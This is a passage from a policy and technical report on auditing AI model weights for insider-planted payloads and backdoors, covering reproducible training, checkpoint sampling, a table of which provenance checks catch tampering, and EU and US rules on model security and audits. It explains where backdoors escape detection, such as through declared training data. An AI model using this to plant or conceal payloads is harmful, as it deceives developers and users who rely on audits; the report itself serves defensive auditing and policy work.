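The difficulty is that honest repeats of the same training run often differ slightly. Computers round after every step, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The chips that train neural networks may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over a long run.

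An auditor who accepts small differences for this reason can't rule out a payload in the low-order bits. To exclude one, the developer has to fix the order of every operation so that a second run on the same kind of hardware gives identical bits. This usually makes training slower.

Repeating a full training run takes about as much computation as the original. If checkpoints were saved regularly, an auditor can instead repeat only some of the stretches between them. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 50 chosen at random. If the attacker interfered in 100 of them, the auditor will almost certainly repeat at least one of those. If the attacker interfered in only one, the chance is 5%. The auditor should also compare the last checkpoint with the published file, which takes little work and catches any edit made after training.

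Repeating the training run cannot expose a backdoor that comes from the declared data, because the second model will learn it too. If the auditor reuses the trainer's random numbers, repeating the run also cannot expose the backdoors in fixed random weights that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable. The table applies when the records are honest and the repeated training gives identical bits.

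| When the payload enters | Signature on the release | Hash recorded when training ended | Full repeat of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After signing | Reveals a change | Reveals a change | Reveals a change |
| Between training and signing | Matches | Reveals a change | Reveals a change |
| During training, through undeclared data or code | Matches | Matches | Reveals a change |
| During training, through the declared data or code | Matches | Matches | Matches |

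In the last case, the auditor has to read the data and code, or test the finished model for planted behaviour. Provenance records don't solve this problem, but the auditor can use them to rule out the other three cases and so have fewer people and systems to investigate.

### Requirements in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a model for its own evaluation, through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission could use this power to support a weight audit, but the article does not require one.

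Article 15, the most relevant part of the EU AI Act, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. Developers could comply in several ways, and the article does not specifically require them to examine the weights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

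The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that American companies have signed it. The code's security measures address the theft of unreleased weights and insider threats. They are meant to stop employees from reaching the weights, whereas a weight audit would look for what an employee had already done to them.

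### Guidance from standards and security agencies

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) catalogues defences and attacks, including backdoors, poisoned models and supply-chain attacks. Its companion guidance on secure software development for generative AI (2024) recommends that organisations verify the integrity and origin of models they acquire, and scan and test them for malicious content before use. This is the nearest thing to an official recommendation to inspect weights, but it is voluntary, and "malicious content" could refer only to code in a pickle file.

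In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the American agency CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries published joint guidelines on secure AI development. They advise developers to compute and share hashes or signatures of model files as soon as training ends, which is the right time to catch the employee in the example above.

In 2024, the US National Security Agency and its partners advised users to inspect imported models in a secure environment and to check them for malicious code with approved AI-specific scanners, where available. An organisation could follow this advice fully with a scanner that never tests the weight values.

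### American laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies as the main difference between its law and the other two.

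California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. They must report tampering only if it causes death or injury.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would treat any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. A company that found a payload planted by an employee would have to report it under this bill, but under California's law only if someone had been hurt. The bill's reporting duty could also discourage companies from examining their weights, since those that never do will have less to report.

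The July text requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need assessments from licensed verification organisations at least every six months. These audits cover a company's policies and management of catastrophic risk, and are not required to include a search of the weights.

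In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals and call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before an advanced model is released. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing.

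The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. These evaluators could ask for checkpoints and training logs while the people who made them are still at the company. The bill is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Its sponsors were still inviting comments on the text in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

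An older Senate bill mentions the weights more directly. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill's safety criteria would include examining a system's training data and weights. Developers would have to hand over the data, weights and code on request, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. This would give the Department of Energy most of what it needs for a weight audit. But evaluators could examine the weights for other reasons, such as measuring dangerous abilities, without testing for a payload.

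In August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) described a White House plan for companies to submit new models voluntarily for testing before release. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it covered the weights. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

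| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it provides that bears on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Cybersecurity for the most capable models, and access for the Commission |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Protection against theft and insiders |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | Checks of origin, and scans of acquired models for malicious content |
| Security agencies' guidance | Advisory | Hashes or signatures after training, and inspection of imported models |
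| California's SB 53 | Binding | Published protections, and reports of tampering that causes death or injury |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Protection of unreleased weights, and reports of any unauthorised change |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |
| S. 2938 | Bill | Weights handed over on request |

No provision in the table requires anyone to search a model's weights for concealed data, networks or behaviour. This is understandable, because nobody has established the error rates of such tests for large models. But lawmakers could already require records that are easier to keep, such as a hash of the finished weights stored outside the company.

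### What developers publish about their own checks

Twelve AI companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies describe how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and what security measures it will take. They devote much more space to keeping outsiders away from the weights than to checking whether an insider has changed them.

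In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that access to model weights would require a second person's approval and that it would limit how fast data could leave the systems storing them. Two-person approval makes secret tampering harder. The limit on outgoing data protects against theft of a whole model, but it would not prevent stolen documents from leaving inside a model the company publishes.

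Developers publish some results of their searches for hidden behaviour. Anthropic audits its models before release, and Microsoft has described its trigger scanner in detail. OpenAI's blueprint also mentions pre-release evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Such audits and evaluations mainly test how a model behaves and what it can do, so they would miss inert data and hidden networks. Public accounts of a developer checking its own finished weights for these are hard to find. Companies may run such checks privately, and some secrecy is sensible because publishing a test helps insiders evade it, but secrecy also leaves customers unable to tell which companies check.

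### How much access auditors should have

The technical case for wide access is strong, because queries alone miss some payloads, and many tests of the weights also need a reference checkpoint or clean fine-tunes.

In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute argued in a letter to the Senate that audits must be mandatory and independent, because under voluntary disclosure companies decide what to reveal (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). This argument is especially strong for hidden payloads, because the company or one of its employees may have planted them.

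The main security objection is that each new person with access to the weights is another route for theft. An auditor could also be careless or dishonest, and one with write access could plant a payload. Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse, since the training data and code may reveal methods that would be very valuable to competitors.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives auditors access to all materials, records, personnel and systems they reasonably need, but lets the developer restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on its premises. Security measures for licensed verification organisations must be narrowly tailored, and each organisation must describe any material limit on its access in its report. This disclosure rule is valuable because it stops a company from presenting a query-only audit as a full one.

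Having auditors work on the premises addresses much of the concern about theft. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If an auditor can take out only a 10-megabyte report, the report can hold at most 1/200,000 of the model. This limit is much less useful for protecting trade secrets, because a valuable training method might fit on two pages. Confidentiality agreements and a ban on working for competitors would protect those better.

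Restrictions can also weaken the evidence, because if auditors may not keep copies of the weights, another team cannot repeat their tests later. The July text requires developers to keep the annual audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but repeating a weight test requires the weights themselves. A developer could keep the exact checkpoint on its own premises for the same period.

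The auditors should work on a read-only copy and put its hash in their report. A developer that runs its models on its own servers could then show an inspector that those servers load the same file. Customers cannot check this themselves, because they see only the model's answers. According to Sharif, no system now in production signs each answer in a way that links it to a particular version of the model.
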